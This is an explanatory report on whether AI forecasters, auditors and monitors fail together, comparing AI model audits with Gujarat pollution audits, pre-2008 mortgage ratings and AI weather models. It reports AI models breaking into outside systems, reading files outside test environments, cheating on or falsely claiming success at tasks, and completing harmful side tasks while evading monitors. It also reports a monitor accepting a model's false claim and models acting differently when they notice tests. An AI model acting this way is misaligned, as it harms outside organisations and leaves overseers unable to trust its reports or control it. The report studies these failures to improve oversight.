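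People can also influence AI models, which learn from what people write. Spiro compared the average errors of the models and the community in five categories: economics, geopolitics, health, society and technology. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. Both overestimated the probability of technology events by about 25 percentage points. This suggests that the models learned biases people already had, in which case an AI forecast could make people more confident in a mistake they were already making.

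But the correlation is based on only five categories and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Shared outcomes may contribute here too, because the earlier period included only 16 technology questions. If unusually few of those events happened, people and models would both look too optimistic. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, but a change that large could easily be chance.

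### Forecasting the effects of AI

Human and AI forecasters both seem to underestimate how fast AI will advance. The best of both have done so every year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one that September. A single surprise proves little, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, though some experts doubt that there is a real problem.

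If the pattern is real, adding people to a team of AI forecasters would not correct it. The pattern would also matter for monitoring, because forecasters who underestimate what AI can do will probably expect its effects too late. A possible explanation is that AI forecasters learn mostly from text about systems weaker than those whose effects they have to predict.

An AI forecaster can also change what it is forecasting. Suppose many companies consult similar systems, which all predict that AI will soon replace junior accountants. The companies stop training juniors, and a few years later there are hardly any. The forecast would count as correct even if junior accountants would still have been useful. Conversely, a warning that leads people to prevent the harm will look like a false alarm. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can therefore hide a shared error or penalise a useful warning.

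To avoid this, a forecaster would have to predict what would happen under each choice. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary forecasting questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what caused the outcome. If hospitals that adopt an AI tool have more deaths the following year, the tool might be the cause, or struggling hospitals might have been quicker to adopt it.

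Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasts. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to find the decision's true effect, then compare that with the forecast. The test can measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses when the question changes from what will happen to what a decision would cause. Success in a game would not prove that an AI can predict the effects of its own deployment.

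## Can AI systems be trusted to audit other AI systems?

Forecasters can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, even if the result is hard to interpret. But auditors of a new AI model usually have to reach a verdict before the model is in wide use, when they have little evidence to check their verdict against. AI systems now do much of this auditing, and some audit the models that will replace them.

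### A model that audited its successor

When a company releases an AI model, it often publishes a system card, a report on how the model performed in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a long assessment of the model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends. The broadest test is an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model works from one of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by people. It plays the user, sets up tools and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores Mythos 5.1 on several dozen scales, such as how readily it helps with misuse and how often it falsely claims to have finished a task.

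Mythos 5, the new model's predecessor, was both the judge and one of the investigators. The other investigator was a variant of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. If Mythos 5 doesn't recognise some behaviour as harmful, it may neither look for it nor penalise it. People read hundreds of transcripts, but the full assessment produced tens of thousands.

The auditor scored its successor, Mythos 5.1, slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, but better than Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models in this way. But an auditor that can't recognise a fault will miss it in every model, so the ranking won't reveal it.

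Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit, including very long tasks, groups of AI agents working together, and languages other than English. Most are gaps in the scenarios, which people can fill by writing more scenarios. Gaps in the judge's understanding are harder to list because somebody has to notice them first.

Anthropic also tests for favouritism by having a model grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour after telling it that either Claude or another company's model wrote them. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude was the author. That bias is small, but because the test changes only the stated author, it can't reveal a mistake that the grader would overlook whoever made it.

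Older models have also failed as testers because they were less capable. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks in which they operate a computer, and it had used earlier models to check these tasks for loopholes. During the training of Mythos 5.1, staff who reviewed records by hand noticed that some tasks rewarded misbehaviour, such as guessing passwords. They then examined every computer-use environment and found that about half rewarded cheating or allowed it. The older models could not find some of the loopholes that the new one found. Weaker models found more of the loopholes when Anthropic gave them more computing time and better instructions, so this kind of failure can be at least partly fixed.

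An outside partner found a fault shared by the auditor and the new model. Fable 5.1, the general-release version of the new model, read files outside its closed test environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, had done the same thing in the same test. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The audit may have missed the fault because it never recreated the right conditions, rather than because both models had it.

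Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and compare it with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and candid, but noted that it omitted some observations and audit gaps that staff had discussed. A review like this can catch a company describing its findings too favourably, but not a problem that nobody at the company has noticed.

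### Testing monitors on real failures

A later investigation by Anthropic offers rarer evidence because it tested monitors on real failures. In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error left the models connected. Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its pre-release audits.

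AI helped to find the incidents, with mixed results. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four. It overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which staff found later while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four incidents and no others as serious.

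Four out of four is a good result, but the search came after the incidents, when Anthropic knew what to look for. The search also can't show how many incidents Claude failed to recognise.

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One monitor, auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they happen and blocks those that look dangerous. Another, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, reads the records afterwards.

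| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions that the later review flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Enough to flag the incident |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden | About 50% | Not published | None |

The review missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted a false claim in the acting system's reasoning. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A monitor can therefore pick up a misconception from the acting system's account of events, even if it didn't start with the same one.

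Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. The review caught the internal research model only because that model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it. The reasoning also helps when a model is hiding something on purpose. In another test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it couldn't. (These aren't miss rates, because some attempts failed for other reasons.)

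The two monitors in the table did poorly on different incidents, so running both would have given some warning of all three. A third kind of monitor, the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three incidents. But Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in cybersecurity exercises, because both raise too many alarms when the assignment is to attack a target.

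Other developers have similar problems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Monitoring is also getting harder, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Testing auditors on planted faults

Researchers can't estimate a reliable detection rate from a few incidents, so they also train faults into models and ask AI auditors to find them. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. AI investigators succeeded most often with black-box tools, which rely only on a model's inputs and outputs. But a tool's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. An auditor's success rate on one set of planted faults may therefore be a poor predictor of its success on another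 set, and a worse predictor for faults that nobody planted.

Safety training can make a model a worse auditor. Testing how an AI agent responds to a criminal requires the auditor to play the criminal, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may refuse the part. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces an auditor designed for this role and reports that existing auditors either refuse or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, making the tested models look safer than they are. Anthropic uses an investigator without safeguards, which may reduce this problem.

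Another problem arises when a model detects that it is being tested. In November, Anthropic used AI tools to examine the internal signals of Mythos 5.2 during its audit. A judge model flagged 43% of transcripts as cases where awareness of being tested had shaped something Mythos 5.2 did, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they notice a test, running thousands more simulated sessions won't correct the result, because the new sessions will have the same bias.

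### A chain of assessments

Developers may eventually rely on AI to do most of the research into whether the next model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could go badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to cause harm.

One proposal uses a series of increasingly capable agents. Agent 1 works with human researchers to estimate the chance that Agent 2 is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the chance looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent 2, which helps assess Agent 3. People do a smaller share of the work each time. The plan depends on the first agent not scheming, and on each agent being capable enough to assess one slightly more capable than itself.

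Some of this work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical proof is valid. But nobody can safely test a powerful agent by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much these reveal about the agent. Human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. Most 19th-century physicists, for instance, believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves.

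Training could make such errors harder to find. Developers reward AI research agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so training discourages the mistakes reviewers spot but may reinforce those they don't. The mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Human review may then be a much less independent check than it appears, because the agent has in effect learned from what reviewers miss.

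Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. People can catch many such errors today, but catching them will be harder when the work is an argument about a more capable agent. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. And agents can produce research faster than people can read it carefully.

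In most sciences, researchers eventually discover their mistakes because later experiments fail. Here, the developer might discover a mistaken assessment only after relying on it to deploy a dangerous agent. Agent 2 would also have joined the team assessing Agent 3, so an error at one step could weaken later steps.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, together they provide much less evidence than they seem to.

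For example, suppose the odds that the agent is safe start at 1 to 1, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming (a likelihood ratio of 2). If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all amount to the same piece of evidence, they only double the odds, and the chance falls only to about 33%.

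Real papers would usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes. A scheming agent passes each test half the time if the shared theory is right, but passes every test if the theory is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the chance that a scheming agent passes all ten tests is

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

Passing all ten therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 1/0.101, or about 9.9. More papers that rely on the same theory can't raise this factor above 10, just as more monitors can't catch errors that all of them would miss.

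The overlap between papers can also change suddenly. If a new agent gains an ability that earlier papers assumed it would lack, all those papers may become unreliable at once, much as Ariane 5's flight path caused both of its guidance units to fail. Reading only the few most important papers would simplify the problem, but if an AI system chose them, the assessment would depend on that system's judgement.

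Safety assessments already combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. This conclusion rests on four claims, two that such misalignment is unlikely and two that it is only somewhat unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Together they can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they are at least partly independent. A blind spot in Claude's auditing could weaken two of them by making both earlier and current models look safer than they are.

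Outside events can change such a conclusion more than further evidence of the same kind can. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

### Seven techniques, seven ways to fail

A developer could try to make the next agent safe by combining several alignment techniques, so that one might work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines how far seven such techniques are vulnerable to the same seven conditions.

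Three of the techniques are fairly easy to add to current training methods. Developers can train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on guidance from a weaker supervisor in the hope that the stronger model will generalise from it correctly. Two others are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and representation engineering, which identifies and alters a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty. The last two would require larger changes. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, which are then trained on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts events but has no goals.

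| Condition | Techniques vulnerable | Techniques not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | 6 | Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | 4 (1 unclear) | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned | 4 | Debate, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
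| Training on one narrow bad behaviour causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | 3 (1 unclear) | Human ratings, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | 2 (1 unclear) | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak supervision, representation engineering |

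The easiest techniques to adopt have the most weaknesses in common. If a developer combined human ratings, AI ratings and weak supervision, all three would be vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because they share only one vulnerability, bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading AI system.

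The table records Dung and Mai's judgement, not experimental results, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their discussion contradicts the table in places. They describe iterated amplification as potentially vulnerable to deception and collusion, which would give that technique four weaknesses instead of two. They also treat high capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, though the table marks this as unclear, and at one point they suggest that representation engineering avoids bad generalisation.

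The choice of techniques also affects the result. Three of the seven are variations on learning from feedback, so their similar weaknesses are unsurprising. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily fail together, because Dung and Mai count a technique as vulnerable if the condition gives it a non-negligible chance of failing. That chance could be 5% for one technique and 90% for another.

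The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which Dung and Mai regard as promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the table.

### How much can people check?

Defenders of automated safety research can reply that some important tasks are easier to check than to do, as factoring is. Anthropic uses a classifier to find cases where a model's final report contradicts the record of what it did. On the same training tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, but the decline suggests that developers can measure and reduce some kinds of dishonesty.

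The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that much of safety research is ordinary science, in which researchers make predictions and test them with experiments. If AI agents do this work well, he says, people can judge many of the results without trusting the agents.

Bowkis and colleagues respond that even experiments that look straightforward involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to interpret a transcript. Both sides seem to be right about different parts of the work. An experiment can show whether an auditor finds the faults researchers planted in a model. But researchers have to judge whether those faults resemble the ones a future model will develop on its own, and the safety assessment depends on that judgement.

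Another reply is that human researchers have shared biases too. They read the same papers, use the same methods and often learn from the same teachers. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and their own example, the aether, is a mistake people made without AI. They argue that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research because agents face pressure to win approval, make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and are more similar to one another than people are. These reasons are plausible, but they haven't measured the difference. One study they propose would have agents continue research projects whose results are already known, and compare the agents' work with that of people.

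Researchers could also use cheap AI research to question shared assumptions. In the example of the ten papers, another ten that relied on the same theory would raise the odds of safety only from 9.9:1 to almost 10:1. If researchers instead tested the theory and reduced the chance that it was wrong from 10% to 2%, the original ten papers would raise the odds to about 48:1. But somebody would first have to notice that all ten papers relied on the theory, and an AI researcher trained on the same material might take it for granted too.

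## Do the people who run AI monitors have reason to find faults?

An auditor who can recognise a fault may still have reasons not to report it. If one company pays for several monitors, or decides when they sound an alarm, it can give the people who run them the same reason. The monitors may then all fail to report the same errors, even if they have nothing technical in common.

### How an incentive becomes a common cause

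Suppose a company runs three monitors from different suppliers. Each monitor gives every decision a risk score, and the company sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. At the normal setting, each monitor misses 10% of errors. But alarms slow work down, so the company raises all three thresholds for the half of the year when deadlines are close, and each monitor then misses 50%. At either setting, the monitors miss errors independently.

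If errors occur at a steady rate, each monitor misses 30% of them over the year. If the monitors missed errors independently, 2.7% (0.3³) would get past all three. The true figure is 6.3%, the average of 0.1% and 12.5%, and 99% of those errors get through near deadlines. The mathematics is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard cases, except that the chance of a miss depends on the company's schedule instead of the case's difficulty. Adding a fourth monitor would lower the figure to 3.1%, while leaving the thresholds alone would lower it to 0.1%.

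A company can limit its monitoring without meaning to hide anything. Anthropic, for example, left two kinds of monitor out of its cybersecurity exercises to avoid constant alarms.

A company that can choose which auditor's findings to publish can undo the benefit of having many auditors. Suppose ten auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If all ten publish their findings, the chance that nobody reports the fault is about one in 10 million. But if the company can hear all ten opinions in private and publish only one, there is an 89% chance that at least one auditor will have missed the fault and the company can publish that opinion, and each extra auditor raises that chance.

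### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most hired and paid a private auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper: audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

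*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

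Working with the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
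- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the college staff also took readings at factories that had remained under the old system. The auditors at those factories had reported only 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the college staff found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

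Under the new system, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The factories also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those factories risked the most from an honest report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories in the new system, so better auditors or equipment don't explain the change. The auditors and the college staff used the same technology and procedures. Changing the incentives was therefore enough to remove most of the false reports, without introducing different technology or procedures. But if the shared equipment had been faulty, the repeat visits would have reproduced the error.

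The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. A higher fee alone does little if the factory can pay the auditor on the side, and repeat visits are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still wins business. Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study.

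### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Gujarat's auditors had sound methods but bad incentives. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis had both bad incentives and faulty models, so it is harder to tell how much harm each problem caused.

Banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold investors securities backed by the repayments. A triple-A rating was supposed to mean that the investor was almost certain to get paid. The bank that issued the securities paid the agency that rated them, and could take its business to a rival. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. The commission blamed flawed computer models as well as pressure from the firms that paid for ratings.

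Either fault could have produced bad ratings without the other. If every agency's model underestimates the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, agencies that work for investors will overrate the same securities as agencies that work for banks. An agency with an excellent model can still inflate its ratings to keep a client.

Banks also knew enough about the rating models to adjust a pool of loans until it just earned the desired rating. Suppose a model overrates some loans and underrates others, so that its errors average out to zero. A banker who can try many combinations will fill the pool with overrated loans, because they are the cheapest way to get a given rating. The security will then be overrated even if the agency is completely honest, and a second agency using the same model will give it the same rating. An AI developer that revises a system until a familiar monitor stops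 flagging problems could get a misleading pass in the same way.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that tried to isolate the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. The team that monitored existing securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. A blind spot shared by the whole agency can't explain that gap, but the teams may have differed in other ways. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

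Griffin and Tang found in a 2012 study that a leading agency had often approved larger triple-A portions than its own main model implied. Payment by issuers therefore probably made ratings worse than the models alone would have. But none of these studies shows what share of the failed mortgage ratings it caused, and Strobl and Xia's evidence concerns companies, not mortgages. If investors had paid for every rating but the agencies had kept the same models, some of the same securities would still have received triple-A ratings.

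### Who pays for AI monitoring

Like Gujarat's factories, AI developers usually choose and pay whoever checks them. They also build many of the monitors themselves, as Anthropic did when it used an earlier Claude model to audit its successor. A great deal of money can depend on the result. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

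Finding a fault is also not enough if the people warned about it have reasons to ignore the warning. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, staff had already noticed a danger, and more monitors reporting to the same executives might have made no difference.

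Some companies sell both the acting system and its monitor. GitHub, for example, offers a Copilot agent that drafts pull requests and a Copilot tool that reviews them. If the reviewer kept finding serious faults in the agent's code, it would help customers but embarrass GitHub. This doesn't show that the reviewer is lenient, and GitHub also has a reason to make it strict, because a reputation for catching bugs would help sell it. But a customer who buys both products relies on one company to decide how strict the review should be.

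Hiring outsiders removes some of these conflicts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the non-profit evaluator METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under its stated standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

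Such a standard can be hard to apply to a company like Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and said they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic to survive, but the group would lose business if Claude became known as unsafe. The findings of Accenture's evaluation team could therefore hurt the team's own colleagues.

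METR has relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can't do them without the companies' cooperation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, even a formally independent auditor may believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. If every evaluator needs access from the same few companies, they all have some reason to soften their criticism.

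Auditors who work inside a company may also face social pressure not to criticise it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that embedded auditors make friends with the staff and then find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping auditors away from staff would make faults harder to find.

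Anthropic also reserves the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from evaluators' reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that the distinction will be so clear, because she expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

An outside auditor that uses the company's models can also share the company's blind spots. *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that an advisory firm now sells external quality assessments by a team of mostly AI agents. Such assessments normally review a company's internal audit department, not an AI model, but they show that an outside assessor can hand most of its work to AI. If an auditor of OpenAI used GPT models to read thousands of transcripts, it might miss what OpenAI's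 own monitors missed, even if it had no financial tie to the company.

### What the rules require

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The agreement sets dates for a White House accord that the companies signed in September. Under the accord, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls work, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

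Each company chooses its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Under the accord, an independent committee of the company's board will receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the problems are fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This may reduce the pressure on auditors, because their reports will reach people other than the managers whose work they criticise, although the committee is still part of the company.

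The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these safeguards. Another professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without a credible market, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. This is consistent with the case of Gujarat, where the usual fee wouldn't cover a proper audit.

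The European Union's rules are more specific. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators in addition to the company's own tests. Developers can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The developer normally chooses the evaluators here too, but the Act also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

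The White House accord's four layers include no rule about which AI tools an auditor uses, and the EU code doesn't appear to have one either. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. But an auditor who pays the normal price for the audited company's model is a customer, so they might have nothing to disclose under that requirement.

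The same proposal recommends safeguards from older professions, such as a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling other services to audited companies. It also warns that excluding every expert with ties to the industry could leave too few auditors. Experience elsewhere suggests such safeguards leave the basic incentive in place. In 2002, US law restricted the other services that financial auditors could sell to their clients, but clients still chose and paid their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

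### Reasons to find faults

Developers and auditors can also suffer if they miss a fault. A developer whose model causes harm may lose customers, face lawsuits or invite regulation, and an auditor who approved the model may lose credibility. AI companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings. Mascellino notes that before the accord, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments. Some of these cases affected other organisations, which might have revealed them anyway.

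Competition also seems to have made companies accept more scrutiny. After Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, but argues that these agreements fall short of the access Altman had promised.

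Legal liability gives companies a reason to disclose risks, but not necessarily to look for particular faults. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports. A company that sells shares can be sued for hiding serious risks, and a broad warning gives it some protection, but investors can't learn from such a warning whether a specific model is safe. An auditor's report of a specific fault would be more useful to the public but more awkward for the company.

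Auditors benefit from a reputation for whatever their customers want. In Gujarat the customers were factories, so a reputation for leniency was valuable. A software firm that buys a code reviewer for its own product wants a strict one, because the firm is harmed by the bugs it misses. An insurer that covers harm from AI agents would also want strict tests. Market incentives should therefore work best where the buyer of a monitor is harmed by what it misses, and worst where the harm falls on outsiders, as it did in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

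Auditors can also earn a reputation for accuracy only if someone checks whether they were right. In Gujarat's new system, a second team typically repeated the readings within about ten days, and by the second year auditors' pay depended on how the two sets compared. An AI auditor who finds a security hole can show that it exists, but a report that a model has no hidden goals may be wrong for years before anyone can prove it, long after the auditor has been paid.

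## Do monitors fail together when a warning matters most?

A well-made, honestly run monitor can still be least accurate on the cases that matter most. Its average miss rate can hide this, because that rate comes mainly from ordinary cases. If several monitors are weak on the same rare cases, they will often fail together on those cases, even if they seldom do on others. This could happen because a case is new to every system that learned from the same past data, because one event or update changes all the systems at once, or because the systems react to one another.

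### What an average can hide

Suppose an acting system makes 10,000 errors, 100 of which are both unusual and serious. A monitor misses 450 of the 9,900 ordinary errors and 50 of the 100 serious ones. Its overall miss rate is 5% (500 of 10,000), even though it misses half of the serious errors. The rate would still be 5% if it missed all 100 serious errors and 400 ordinary ones.

If an owner adds a second monitor with the same record and squares the 5% average, they will expect 25 of the 10,000 errors to get past both monitors, including fewer than one of the serious ones. If the monitors miss errors independently within each group, about 20 ordinary errors and 25 serious ones will get past both. If they have the same blind spot and miss the same 50 serious errors, the second monitor adds no protection against those errors.

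A shared blind spot accounts for only about half of the damage in this example. Serious errors rise from under one to 25 just because both monitors find these cases hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and from 25 to 50 because they miss the same ones. Studies of rare events usually measure how hard the cases are for each system, but rarely how often the systems miss the same cases.

### Cases that the past does not contain

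Weather forecasting is a good test case because instruments record the outcome every day and most AI models learn from the same archive, a reconstruction of the world's past weather called ERA5. Developers have typically trained them on data from 1979 to 2017. Older models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. AI doesn't cause the storms it forecasts, so comparing the two kinds of model isolates the effect of novelty.

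Google DeepMind's AI model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model has also predicted storms' paths in 2026 more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. But the archive of past weather already includes most kinds of hurricanes.

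Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on a version of the archive without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They then tested it on 20 storms that had reached Category 5, the strongest class, and it failed badly. Even when a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A routine test would not have revealed the problem, because the model did about as well on everyday weather and weaker storms as one trained on the full archive.

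The team trained five copies of the model from different random settings and ran each from 51 slightly different starting conditions, producing 255 forecasts. None of them showed pressures as low as the storms actually reached. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of them began with the storm weakening. Someone who took this agreement as a sign of reliability would have been confident in a wrong forecast.

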